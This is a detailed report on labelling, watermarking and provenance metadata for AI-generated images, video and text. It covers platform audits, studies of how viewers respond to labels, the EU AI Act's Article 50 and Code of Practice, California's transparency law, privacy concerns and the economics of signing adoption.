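On 9 May 2024, TikTok became the first video platform to start reading C2PA's Content Credentials. TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) warned that automatic labelling might increase slowly, because it depended on other companies adding this metadata. TikTok also promised to attach Content Credentials to its own content, so that they would remain on downloaded videos. For the previous year, it had required creators to label realistic AI content, though it was unclear how well TikTok enforced this, according to Fortune (2024).

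LinkedIn adopted Content Credentials the same month, and Pinterest introduced "AI modified" labels in April 2025, according to Miseviciute's (2026) guide for advertisers, *Platform AI labeling in 2026*.

### Two audits

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested these promises in the autumn of 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, with 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos, although it had begun reading Content Credentials well over a year earlier. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

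Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table combines the audit's results with what IPTC concluded about the marks each platform could use. The "IPTC tag" is a field in ordinary photo metadata that records whether AI made the picture.

| Platform | Share labelled | Marks the platform used or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Used Google's and OpenAI's C2PA manifests, missed the IPTC tag |
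| Pinterest | 67% | Used the IPTC tag and OpenAI's manifests, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About half | Labelled everything from OpenAI, missed the IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed the IPTC tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Used the IPTC tag, apparently not C2PA manifests |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Google's generators had helped by adding C2PA metadata more consistently.

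LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled files from two of the three generators reliably but missed those from the third, which would explain why both scored 67 percent. This kind of failure is easier to fix than unreliable software. LinkedIn could probably have labelled nearly all the test files by reading one more field.

The audits tested an easy case, because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. The platforms probably label a smaller share of deceptive content, whose makers can avoid or remove the marks.

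### One picture on its way to the feed

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a picture of a flooded railway station and posts it on a social network. If the tool adds no mark, the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or on software that looks for traces of AI generation.

The generator may also mark a picture in a format that the platform doesn't check. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that Meta's own generator, meta.ai, did not seem to add Content Credentials. It used the IPTC tag instead, so LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed its pictures. Google and OpenAI both added C2PA manifests but followed different versions of the specification, and Pinterest could use only OpenAI's simpler manifests. IPTC recommends that every generator add both the tag and a manifest. This would get more pictures labelled, but the tag has no signature, so anyone can delete it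 or add it to a real photograph.

A screenshot or an editing app may remove the metadata before the picture reaches the platform. In the March audit, even the device used for uploading affected whether a label appeared.

The platform then usually compresses the picture and saves a new copy. It can still label that copy if it reads the metadata first and keeps the result in its own records. But if the new copy has no mark and someone downloads it and posts it on another platform, that platform has nothing to read. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) acknowledged this problem and announced an invisible watermark for videos made with its AI tools and for uploads with Content Credentials. Only TikTok can read the watermark, which makes it harder for others to remove but also means Instagram can't use it to label the same video.

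Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing users a label. This may have happened at Instagram, which had labelled pictures in 2024 because of their C2PA records. Outside auditors can't tell whether Instagram ignores a mark or reads it without showing a label. US phone companies can likewise check a call's signature without telling the customer the result.

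Finally, platforms may put the label where few people will see it. In September 2024, Meta moved the label for pictures that AI had only edited into the three-dot menu above a post, according to Computing's *Facebook and Instagram to hide AI-edited image labels*. YouTube kept the label on longer videos in the expanded description until May 2026. It then moved the label to just below the player and began labelling some undisclosed AI videos automatically, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

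### Three billion labels

The platforms' own figures look much better than the audit results. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. In November 2025, TikTok had reported 1.3 billion labelled videos.

A count of labels doesn't show what share of AI content is labelled. TikTok would have labelled about 90 percent of its AI content if it had 3.3 billion pieces, but only a third if it had 9 billion. The increase since November could come from better labelling or from more AI videos. The count also doesn't show how many labels were wrong. It combines labels from Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own disclosures, so it doesn't show how well any one method works either.

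The one-third result from the March audit can't be used to estimate the missing total. Indicator's test used files from outside generators, while TikTok's count includes videos made with its own tools, which are much easier for it to recognise. To estimate a rate, someone would have to take a random sample of TikTok posts and identify the AI-made ones without relying on TikTok's labels.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports similar counts for Instagram. Over 29 days in October 2024, the "AI info" label received more than 1 trillion views and more than 60 million actions, such as clicks to learn more. That is about one action for every 17,000 views. Meta counts a view whenever the app displays the label, whether or not the user notices it.

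### What a platform gains and loses

Labelling takes engineering time, especially when generators use different fields and versions. But LinkedIn could already read Google's manifests and Pinterest the IPTC tag, so the technology the other platforms needed already existed. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. The platforms also faced little legal pressure in the United States, where California's duties for large platforms begin only in January 2027.

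Platforms have more reason to worry about angry creators. In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on any picture whose metadata recorded the use of an AI tool, even for a small adjustment. Photographers objected that this made real photographs look fake. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info" without changing which pictures got the label, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Two months later Meta hid the label for edited pictures, which protected those photographers but also made deceptive edits to real photographs harder to notice.

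Automatic detection can make a different kind of error by flagging work made without any AI. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) describes creators who see such a label as a "scarlet letter".

A label may also reduce interest in a post. Miseviciute describes two experiments by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer, in which almost 700 people saw identical posts with different labels. Emotional posts labelled "AI-generated" scored about 46 points lower for emotional engagement than those labelled as human-made. The drop was about 27 points for posts with a rational appeal. Miseviciute was writing for Billo, a company that promotes advertising by human creators, so the choice of evidence may not be neutral. In contrast, *It Works When It Works*, a study of political images, found that labels had no effect on whether people said they would engage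 with a post.

If labels put viewers off, a creator who discloses AI use loses some of the audience, while one who doesn't loses only if the platform finds out. YouTube says that a label alone doesn't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, but viewers may still scroll past a labelled video.

Advertisers pay the platforms directly, and Meta also supplies advertisers with AI tools for making ads. Miseviciute reports that since June 2026 Meta has put the AI label for ads made with those tools in the "About this ad" section, behind the three-dot menu. TikTok is stricter and rejects or restricts ads with undisclosed AI content.

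Resemble AI, which sells AI detection, examined about 37,000 files from Facebook and Instagram ads by 509 brands. It flagged 3,379 of them, or one in 11, as containing AI media, and only two of those disclosed it, according to *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). The company has a commercial reason to find undisclosed AI, and its detector will have made mistakes. But if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the files made without AI, that would account for only about 340 of the 3,379, and at most two of the remaining 3,000 or so would have disclosed AI use.

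Instagram has since begun to penalise missing labels. In May 2026 it introduced an optional "AI creator" label and said using it would not affect recommendations. By the end of August, accounts featuring an AI-generated person had to carry a new label or lose their place in recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. On 2 December Instagram extended the penalty to individual realistic-looking images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Meta had previously required users to label realistic video and audio, but not images.

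This gives creators a better reason to disclose, but an honest photographer whose work is wrongly detected as AI-generated now loses viewers as well as some credibility. Instagram admits that its systems will make mistakes and lets creators ask for a review.

### What viewers do with a label

An AI label describes how a picture was made, but viewers often take it as a judgment on the accompanying story. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this by asking 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States whether the claims in news posts were true. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels on the AI-generated images, and some saw labels with deliberate mistakes. The table compares the people who saw labels with those who saw none.

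| Post | Effect of seeing labels in the experiment |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| True claim with an AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim with a real photograph | More people believed it |
| True claim with a real photograph | No clear change |

The benefit in the first row was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label, and 82.1 percent when it did not. Across all posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Labelling may therefore make readers trust an accurate newspaper report less when it is illustrated with an AI picture, and trust a false caption on an old photograph more.

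Labels on text have had mixed effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that effect in a representative sample of British adults, but little other change. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, which persuaded them about equally well with or without a label. A label can therefore make people doubt a text's accuracy without making its argument less persuasive. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which labels made false information more credible and true information less so. The increased credibility of false information conflicts with what Höltervennhoff and colleagues found for false claims with AI images, so findings about labels on text may not apply to images.

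Viewers also judge for themselves what is AI-generated, and labels don't reliably correct those judgments. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic. People who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real.

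Labels can also change how people see unlabelled pictures, since viewers who expect a platform to label AI images may assume that a picture without a label is real. *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label. Participants rated whether the event in each post had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

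Labelling an AI image lowered its rating by about 0.09, and the wording "Misleading" worked no better than "AI-generated". People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images about 0.02 higher. Some of that rise is welcome, because it was clearest for real photographs. For unlabelled AI images, the rise was about 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on this side effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. According to its analysis, labels elsewhere made an unlabelled image seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious in general, and these two reactions cancelled out.

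The German figures give a rough estimate of the share of AI images a platform must label before the labels reduce belief in AI images overall. If belief falls by 0.091 for each labelled image and rises by 0.011 for each unlabelled one, the researchers' estimate for AI images, the two effects balance when the platform labels about 11 percent. With their average for all unlabelled pictures, 0.019, the balance point is about 17 percent. Instagram's 14 percent in the March audit falls between the two, while the other four platforms were well above both. Instagram's actual balance point is probably lower than these estimates, because people who rarely see a label have less reason to read anything into its absence.

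## The legal requirements that began in August 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies in Europe and the United States mostly decided for themselves whether to mark their output. Fábrega and colleagues argue that marking is unlikely to suit these companies' business interests, so it may become common only under outside pressure. They collected 43 bills and laws on marking from 2022 to the start of 2025. Most were American, and only seven had passed.

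Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both began to apply on 2 August 2026. Both require the makers of AI generators to mark what their systems produce and to let people check for the marks. Other duties take effect in stages.

| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 applies to new AI systems | AI generators with more than 1 million monthly users must mark pictures, video and sound |
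| 30 September 2026 | | An amendment extends this to smaller generators |
| 2 December 2026 | Article 50 applies to older AI systems too | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Duties begin for large platforms and model-hosting sites |
| 2 February 2027 | Detectors from companies that signed the Code of Practice must work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | Duties begin for makers of new cameras, phones and recorders |

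### Article 50 of the AI Act

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a picture of a real railway station under water. Article 50 requires the company behind the tool, the "provider", to mark the picture in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. If a bus company puts the picture in an advertisement, the bus company becomes a "deployer". It must tell viewers that the picture is artificial because the picture counts as a deepfake: it resembles a real place and could pass as authentic.

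A private person who posts the same picture for fun has no such duty, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which IPTC (2026) quotes, excludes personal, non-professional use.

Deployers must disclose that text is AI-written if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A newspaper is exempt if an editor reviews the text and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

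AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Code of Practice for AI companies

Article 50 requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". It doesn't specify, for example, how much cropping a watermark has to survive. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail.

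Companies that sign the Code can rely on its measures to show that they comply with Article 50. Others have to prove that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will each assess those methods.

The table shows what the Code asks of providers.

| Subject | What signatories must do | What is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Add signed metadata and an invisible watermark to pictures, sound, video and documents, and a watermark alone to plain text longer than 200 tokens | Keep logs or fingerprints of the output, or record what kind of edit the AI made |
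| Preserving marks | Keep the metadata on files that users feed into the AI system, and forbid users to remove it | Preserve metadata on any platform or search engine the company runs |
| Detection | Offer a free tool that checks for the company's own marks | Look for traces of AI in files that have lost their marks |
| Testing | Measure error rates, including after common edits and deliberate attacks | Bring in independent experts |
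| Working together | Connect the company's watermark detector with others by 2 February 2027 | Help to write common standards |

The Code requires two marks on most content because no single method meets all four of Article 50's requirements. It doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC concludes that only C2PA's fits its description.

A company must give the public access to its detector for pictures, video and sound that may reach the public. It may limit its text detector to verified experts such as regulators, reporters and researchers, because text watermarks are less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI do this. The Code allows the restriction only until better methods appear.

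A detector must also show users whether its result came from metadata, a watermark or something else. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must recognise the old marks. If the company goes out of business, it must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check the company's AI-generated content.

The February deadline addresses a problem for anyone who finds a picture without a manifest. A reporter who wants to know whether AI made it has to try one company's detector after another. The Code gives companies several ways to fix this:

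- They can adopt a common method for sending a query to the right detectors.
- They can add a "signpost" to each file, a mark that anyone can read and that identifies the detector to use.
- They can build a shared detector.
- They can use another method that works as well.

A signpost would show recipients where to look to check a watermark, as the domain name in a DKIM signature does for an email. But a forger could read the signpost too, and would know when he had removed it.

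The testing rules are the weakest part of the Code. They list ordinary changes that marks should survive, including compression, cropping, screenshots, photographs of a screen, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, but set no passing threshold for any of them. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own benchmarks.

OpenAI's text detector, for example, missed most marked passages after a quarter of the words were replaced with synonyms, a change on the Code's list. To call this a breach, a regulator would have to argue that a better result was technically feasible, and OpenAI could cite the published limits on all text watermarks in response.

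### Labels for deepfakes

The second half of the Code is for deployers, such as the bus company. A label must show the letters "AI", and deployers can use a free EU icon or design their own. Viewers must be able to notice the label straight away, without clicking anything. An audio-only deepfake must begin with a short spoken disclaimer or with another audible signal that the deployer explains to the public. Satire, fiction and art can use a less intrusive disclosure.

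Meta puts the label for AI-edited pictures in a three-dot menu, which would fail this test. But the test doesn't apply to a platform that only hosts a picture someone else made with AI. The Code only encourages platforms to offer uploaders the EU icon or an equally effective label.

Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label indicates the content's artificial origin, not whether people should trust it. Experiments on labels suggest that many viewers won't make this distinction.

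### Who signed, and who did not

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The number had grown to 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the one for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Several prominent companies are missing from the providers' list, including Amazon, Apple, xAI (which makes Grok), ByteDance (which owns TikTok), the image generator Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs. Adobe is also missing, although it helped found C2PA and already attaches manifests to its AI output.

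These companies must still obey Article 50 if they offer AI generators in the European Union. Adobe's absence suggests that not signing is weak evidence that a company is unwilling to mark content. But non-signatories haven't committed to connecting their detectors with others by February, so the common system may not cover Midjourney's pictures or ElevenLabs' voices.

### California's AI Transparency Act

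In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that wrote the Code's rules for providers describe those rules as "aligned" with California's. The two sets of rules are similar for hidden marks and detectors, but California's law doesn't cover text or require anyone to label a deepfake.

California's law took effect in August 2026, but an amendment, SB 1000, replaced many of its requirements on 30 September. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the August requirements. The table compares them with the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026).

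| Subject | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI generators | Those with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any that the public in California can use |
| Hidden mark | Gives the company, system, version, time and an ID number | Also says whether AI created or altered the content |
| Visible label | The company must offer one as an option | No requirement |
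| Checking tool | The company's own | The company's own or a suitable one from someone else |
| If a business licenses the system and disables the marks | The company must revoke the licence within 96 hours | The company must end the licence or send a formal notice within 72 hours |
| Assistive technology for disabled people | Covered | Exempt until 2029 |

SB 1000 also exempts minor changes, such as cropping, sharpening or adjusting the brightness. This should prevent some complaints like those photographers made about Meta's labels in 2024.

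The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but private individuals can't. A company that broke one rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is a small sum for OpenAI but would ruin a student who put a home-made image generator online. The law appears to have covered such students since September. The sums would be far larger if courts treated every unmarked picture as a separate violation.

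The hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. TechInformed points out that C2PA metadata doesn't meet this requirement by itself, since anyone can delete it. But the law allows the mark to link to a permanent website that holds the required information, so a company could put an ID number in a watermark and keep the full record online, much as Young and colleagues propose.

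### Platforms, model-hosting sites and cameras

California's rules for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027. They cover social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reprints the current wording, which the Assembly approved by 78 votes to none. A platform must:

- check whether the content it distributes has provenance data
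- show users whether that data identifies an AI system or a camera as the source
- let users inspect the data, on the platform or through a link
- avoid knowingly removing the data from content that people upload or download.

These duties apply only to data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA manifests and the IPTC tag should qualify. TikTok's watermark, which only TikTok can read, probably doesn't qualify.

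The ban on removing data applies only if the platform acts knowingly and could technically have kept the data. The law doesn't specify whether a platform that compresses a picture has to sign a new manifest to replace the one that no longer matches.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) sets a separate rule for websites where people download AI models, such as Hugging Face. From January, these sites must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't add the required marks. This is the first of these rules to reach open models, but it may be hard to apply. The bill doesn't specify whether a watermarking step that users can turn off, like Stable Diffusion XL's, meets the requirement. On a strict reading, a site couldn't offer a model's weights without the software that adds the mark.

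Model-hosting sites also face a smaller penalty than the other parties. The clause that makes each day a new violation lists AI companies, large platforms and makers of capture devices, but not hosting sites.

From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California must mark recordings by default with the manufacturer, the model and the time. The rule doesn't affect older devices or set a minimum level of security. A camera with a flaw like the Nikon Z6 III's could comply and still sign a picture it didn't take.

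### Other states and countries

The United States has no federal standard for marking AI content. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration might challenge California's law in court because the administration opposes state regulation of AI development. Members of Congress were also preparing a national AI framework that would address whether to override state laws.

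Utah's rules are similar to California's and apply to content created after 6 May 2026. They protect companies that have taken reasonable precautions, but allow $2,500 on top of the $5,000 penalty. Washington's law begins in February 2027. Connecticut requires companies to preserve provenance data.

China has required visible labels and hidden metadata since September 2025. Its platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and label the content accordingly. They must also label content as suspected AI if they find traces of AI generation but no metadata. India has required labels and embedded metadata since February 2026. Its largest social media companies must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and use technical tools to check the answer.

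### The first count of detectors

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for the detectors that the new laws require. They examined 13 companies whose websites had enough traffic to meet California's original threshold:

- Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI
- Adobe, Grok and Midjourney
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make videos of artificial presenters
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate speech and music
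- TikTok.

Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests in all. Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to offer a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

A detector fell short of a perfect result if it missed even one picture, so this finding doesn't show how badly the other five performed. The seven missing detectors are more worrying, because California's law already applied to companies of that size. In the European Union, these companies may still have had until December to comply. SB 1000 now also lets them comply in California by sending users to someone else's tool, if it can read their marks and meets the law's other conditions. The amendment also stops earlier lawsuits over conduct it now allows.

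EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service from European public broadcasters, described four of the public detectors that summer.

| Company | What the detector looks for | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID watermarks and C2PA manifests | Missed an AI picture that someone had photographed on a screen |
| OpenAI | SynthID watermarks and C2PA manifests | Couldn't check video |
| Meta | Meta's own watermark | Missed some of Meta's pictures after cropping |
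| TikTok | C2PA manifests and invisible watermarks from ByteDance's tools | Accepted pictures only up to 20 MB |

Meta told Reuters that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The Code lists cropping and photographing a screen among the ordinary changes that marks should survive.

Anthropic extended its text watermark to older models and Mistral introduced a new watermark, both by the end of the EU's transition period on 2 December. Indicator did its count before that deadline, so the count can't show whether the missing detectors appeared in time.

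### Who has no duty

The table groups the duties by the tasks needed to make a mark useful. The EU column combines Article 50 with the Code.

| Job | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI content | AI companies | AI companies, except for text |
| Mark real photographs and recordings | Nobody | Makers of new devices, from 2028 |
| Preserve marks | AI companies, when their tools edit a marked file | Large platforms, from 2027 |
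| Provide a checking tool | AI companies | AI companies |
| Check what people post | Nobody | Large platforms, from 2027 |
| Tell viewers | Businesses and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Large platforms, from 2027 |
| Block deceptive content | Nobody | Nobody |

The main gap in the EU rules is between the AI company and the viewer. An AI company has to mark the picture of the flooded station, but a social network that removes the metadata on upload doesn't break Article 50. If a private person posted the picture, nobody has to tell viewers that it is artificial. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to the public. Labelling deepfakes is one way to do that, but the act doesn't require platforms to check every picture for a mark.

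California's law covers that gap from January, at least for large platforms. A platform that has to build the software for California could also use it in Europe at little extra cost. But the law places no duty on the person who makes and posts a deepfake. If that person removes the mark before uploading the picture, the platform has nothing to detect and has not broken the law.

### The privacy objection

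WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI, but it has published a report on how C2PA could expose people. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, quotes the report at length.

The report describes a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require her to use editing software that supports C2PA. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad, intending to remain anonymous. Her name is attached to the file, even though she has not used AI.

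WITNESS also describes risks that don't depend on a careless default setting:

- A government could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry valid credentials. The C2PA standard already allows this.
- Someone could collect a photographer's published pictures and use the times, places and device details to work out her movements, even if no single picture reveals much.
- Checking a file can create a record of who looked at it.

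Masnick adds that governments already make people prove their identity to view some content, and that a similar rule for publishing would now be easy to introduce. He thinks such a rule would be harder to oppose if its supporters presented it as a measure against disinformation.

The usual reply is that C2PA doesn't require anyone's name, and that names appear only in a separate, optional statement. The new rules also contain some privacy protections. The Code advises AI companies to keep private information out of the metadata, and detectors must delete submitted files as soon as they have checked them. In California, an AI company's checking tool can display someone's personal information only if that person has agreed after being warned that nobody can remove it from copies already in circulation.

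This reply is correct about the standard but doesn't help the filmmaker, because her software had turned the option on. California's consent rule wouldn't help her either, because it restricts only what an AI company's checking tool displays. The name stays in the file, where any other tool can read it. It would be better for software to leave names out by default and warn users before they export a file that includes one. Neither law requires ordinary editing software to do this.

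California's rules for cameras create a milder version of the same problem. From 2028, new devices must record the time and the device's model by default, though not the owner's name or location. Across many pictures, these details could help identify a photographer. Manufacturers can reduce the risk, as Google did by giving each Pixel photograph a new certificate. In California, AI-generated pictures carry an ID number, and an AI company that keeps records could match the number to a user's account if a court demanded it.

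Masnick has a different complaint about Anthropic's text watermark. It shows only that AI was involved, so it groups people who have good reasons to use AI, such as those writing in a second language and some disabled people, with fraudsters. The watermark carries no information about the user, so it can't expose a source as the filmmaker's metadata did. Anthropic also limits who can use its detector, which gives these writers some protection. But the Code allows such limits only temporarily, and the complaint will become stronger if the detector opens to everyone.

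California's treatment of disabled users has a similar weakness. The state's exemption for assistive technology ends in 2029, and from then on the hidden mark must state whether the AI system is mainly designed to assist disabled people. If a man who has lost his speech records a message with an artificial voice, anyone who checks the file could learn that he probably has a disability.

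## How far the email and telephone record applies to AI-generated content

Writers who compare signed media with older security schemes disagree about how well the comparison holds. In *The Honor System Is Ending*, the security entrepreneur Deepak Gupta groups media files with email, AI agents and software packages, though he is least confident about media. In each case someone makes a claim, signs it and publishes a key, and a receiver checks it.

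The New York politician Alex Bores compared C2PA with HTTPS, the encryption that protects web pages, because people would distrust a bank's website that loaded without it. *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, rejects this comparison. A browser can refuse an insecure page, but a platform that refused every unsigned picture would block most of what people post. The payment card industry also forced websites to adopt HTTPS, but nobody has similar power over everyone who owns a camera.

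### Who gains from signing

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models how each user of a network decides whether to adopt a security technology. Adopting has a fixed cost, and the benefit grows as more people adopt. Below a certain level of adoption, the cost is higher than the benefit for everyone, so nobody starts, even if many would gain from adopting together.

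Suppose a shop would have to spend 100,000 to sign all its mail. It would gain 1 million if every receiver checked the signatures, because fewer customers would fall for forgeries. If the gain is proportional to x, the share of its mail that goes to receivers who check, signing pays when:

1,000,000 × x > 100,000, or x > 10%

These figures are invented, and the gain is simplified to a straight line. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve with diminishing returns, and the shop would break even sooner on that curve.

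If one mailbox provider hosts 30 percent of the shop's customers, its decision to check signatures is worth 300,000 to the shop, three times the cost of signing. If a thousand small providers hosted 0.1 percent each, more than 100 of them would have to start checking before the benefit to the shop exceeded that cost. Gupta notes that four providers cover most consumer email, so a few decisions were enough to change the balance of benefit and cost for nearly every sender.

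A large provider can also refuse unsigned mail. If the shop makes 500,000 from messages to that provider's users, it would lose that entire amount by not signing, even if nobody ever forged its name. Google and Yahoo took this approach with bulk senders in 2024, and Fastmail's *The future of email* describes authentication since then as "a basic prerequisite for reaching inboxes".

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get adoption started: require it of everyone, require it of some, bundle it with something else people want, start within one organisation, agree to adopt together, or subsidise it. Clayton's *Overview of Economic Models* (2013) applied the list to email. He attributed the spread of SPF and DKIM to threatened mandates and to early benefits, which "even the spammers" enjoyed. DMARC spread through coordination, when providers with 70 percent of mailboxes adopted it almost overnight.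 As an example of a subsidy, he cited Sweden's domain registry, which charged less for domains with signed DNS records and saw adoption jump. Sony, by contrast, charges photographers extra for a signing licence.

Neither work discusses AI-generated media, so applying the model to it is a new step. A news agency is in much the same position as the shop. It bears the cost of signing its photographs and gains in proportion to the share of its audience that sees the result.

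By contrast, as more platforms check for an AI company's mark, more of its customers' pictures get a label they may not want. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) points out that users can move to a competitor that doesn't watermark, and that the company paying for the mark may not be the one that benefits. Suppose that marking costs 100,000 and that universal checking would drive away customers worth 500,000. The company loses 100,000 if nobody checks and 600,000 if everyone does, so marking loses money at any level of checking.

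Customers objected when Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites press reports of cancelled subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the mark got more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

A legal mandate changes this calculation by penalizing companies that don't mark their content and by leaving unhappy customers with fewer unmarked competitors to choose from. In this respect AI companies are more like phone companies, which needed a mandate, than like banks that want to protect their email. However, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, expect businesses that buy AI services to welcome watermarks that show how much their staff use those services.

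### Who could do for media what Gmail did for email

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have enough reach to influence how media is marked. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a call by Instagram's chief to "fingerprint real media" instead of tracking AI content. Instagram could encourage this by recommending signed photographs more often, much as it already penalises some unlabelled AI posts.

But social networks have weaker reasons to act than mailbox providers did. Spam annoys Gmail's users and earns Google nothing, while a popular fake brings a social network as much advertising revenue as a popular photograph. Google's rules also applied to bulk senders, most of which had technical staff or paid someone else to send their mail. A rule against unsigned pictures would affect billions of people who can sign their pictures only if their phones do it for them.

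Apple and Google may therefore have more influence than the platforms. Their operating systems run nearly all smartphones, so they could turn on signing for most people who take photos, without those people having to learn anything.

News agencies can benefit from signed pictures before either group acts. Ozment and Schechter give the example of fax machines, which companies first bought to connect their own offices. Similarly, an agency that gives its photographers signing cameras and checks every picture on arrival can catch a substituted file even if no platform ever shows a credential.

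### What a missing mark means

Ozment and Schechter describe how, before DMARC, an email receiver who didn't know whether a sender signed all its messages had to either accept forgeries or lose real messages. A domain can now remove that uncertainty by publishing a policy, but a picture on a social network often has no named source whose policy could be looked up.

Without that information, a viewer can only estimate. The calculations below use assumed rates and basic probability. Take 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are synthetic and 900 are real. Suppose that AI companies mark 67 percent of the synthetic ones and that no real picture carries an AI-origin mark. There are then 933 unmarked pictures, and 33 of them are synthetic, or 3.5 percent. If s is the synthetic share and m is the share of synthetic pictures with a mark:

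chance that an unmarked picture is synthetic = s(1 − m) / (1 − sm)

Without any marking, the chance would be 10 percent. Marking makes an unmarked picture less likely to be synthetic on average, but the trust this creates also helps a deceiver who avoids the mark. The 67 percent is an average over everyone who uses AI tools, most of whom have no reason to remove a mark. If all 100 synthetic pictures came from people who avoided marks, an unmarked picture would still have a 10 percent chance of being synthetic, and a viewer who assumed 3.5 percent would be too trusting.

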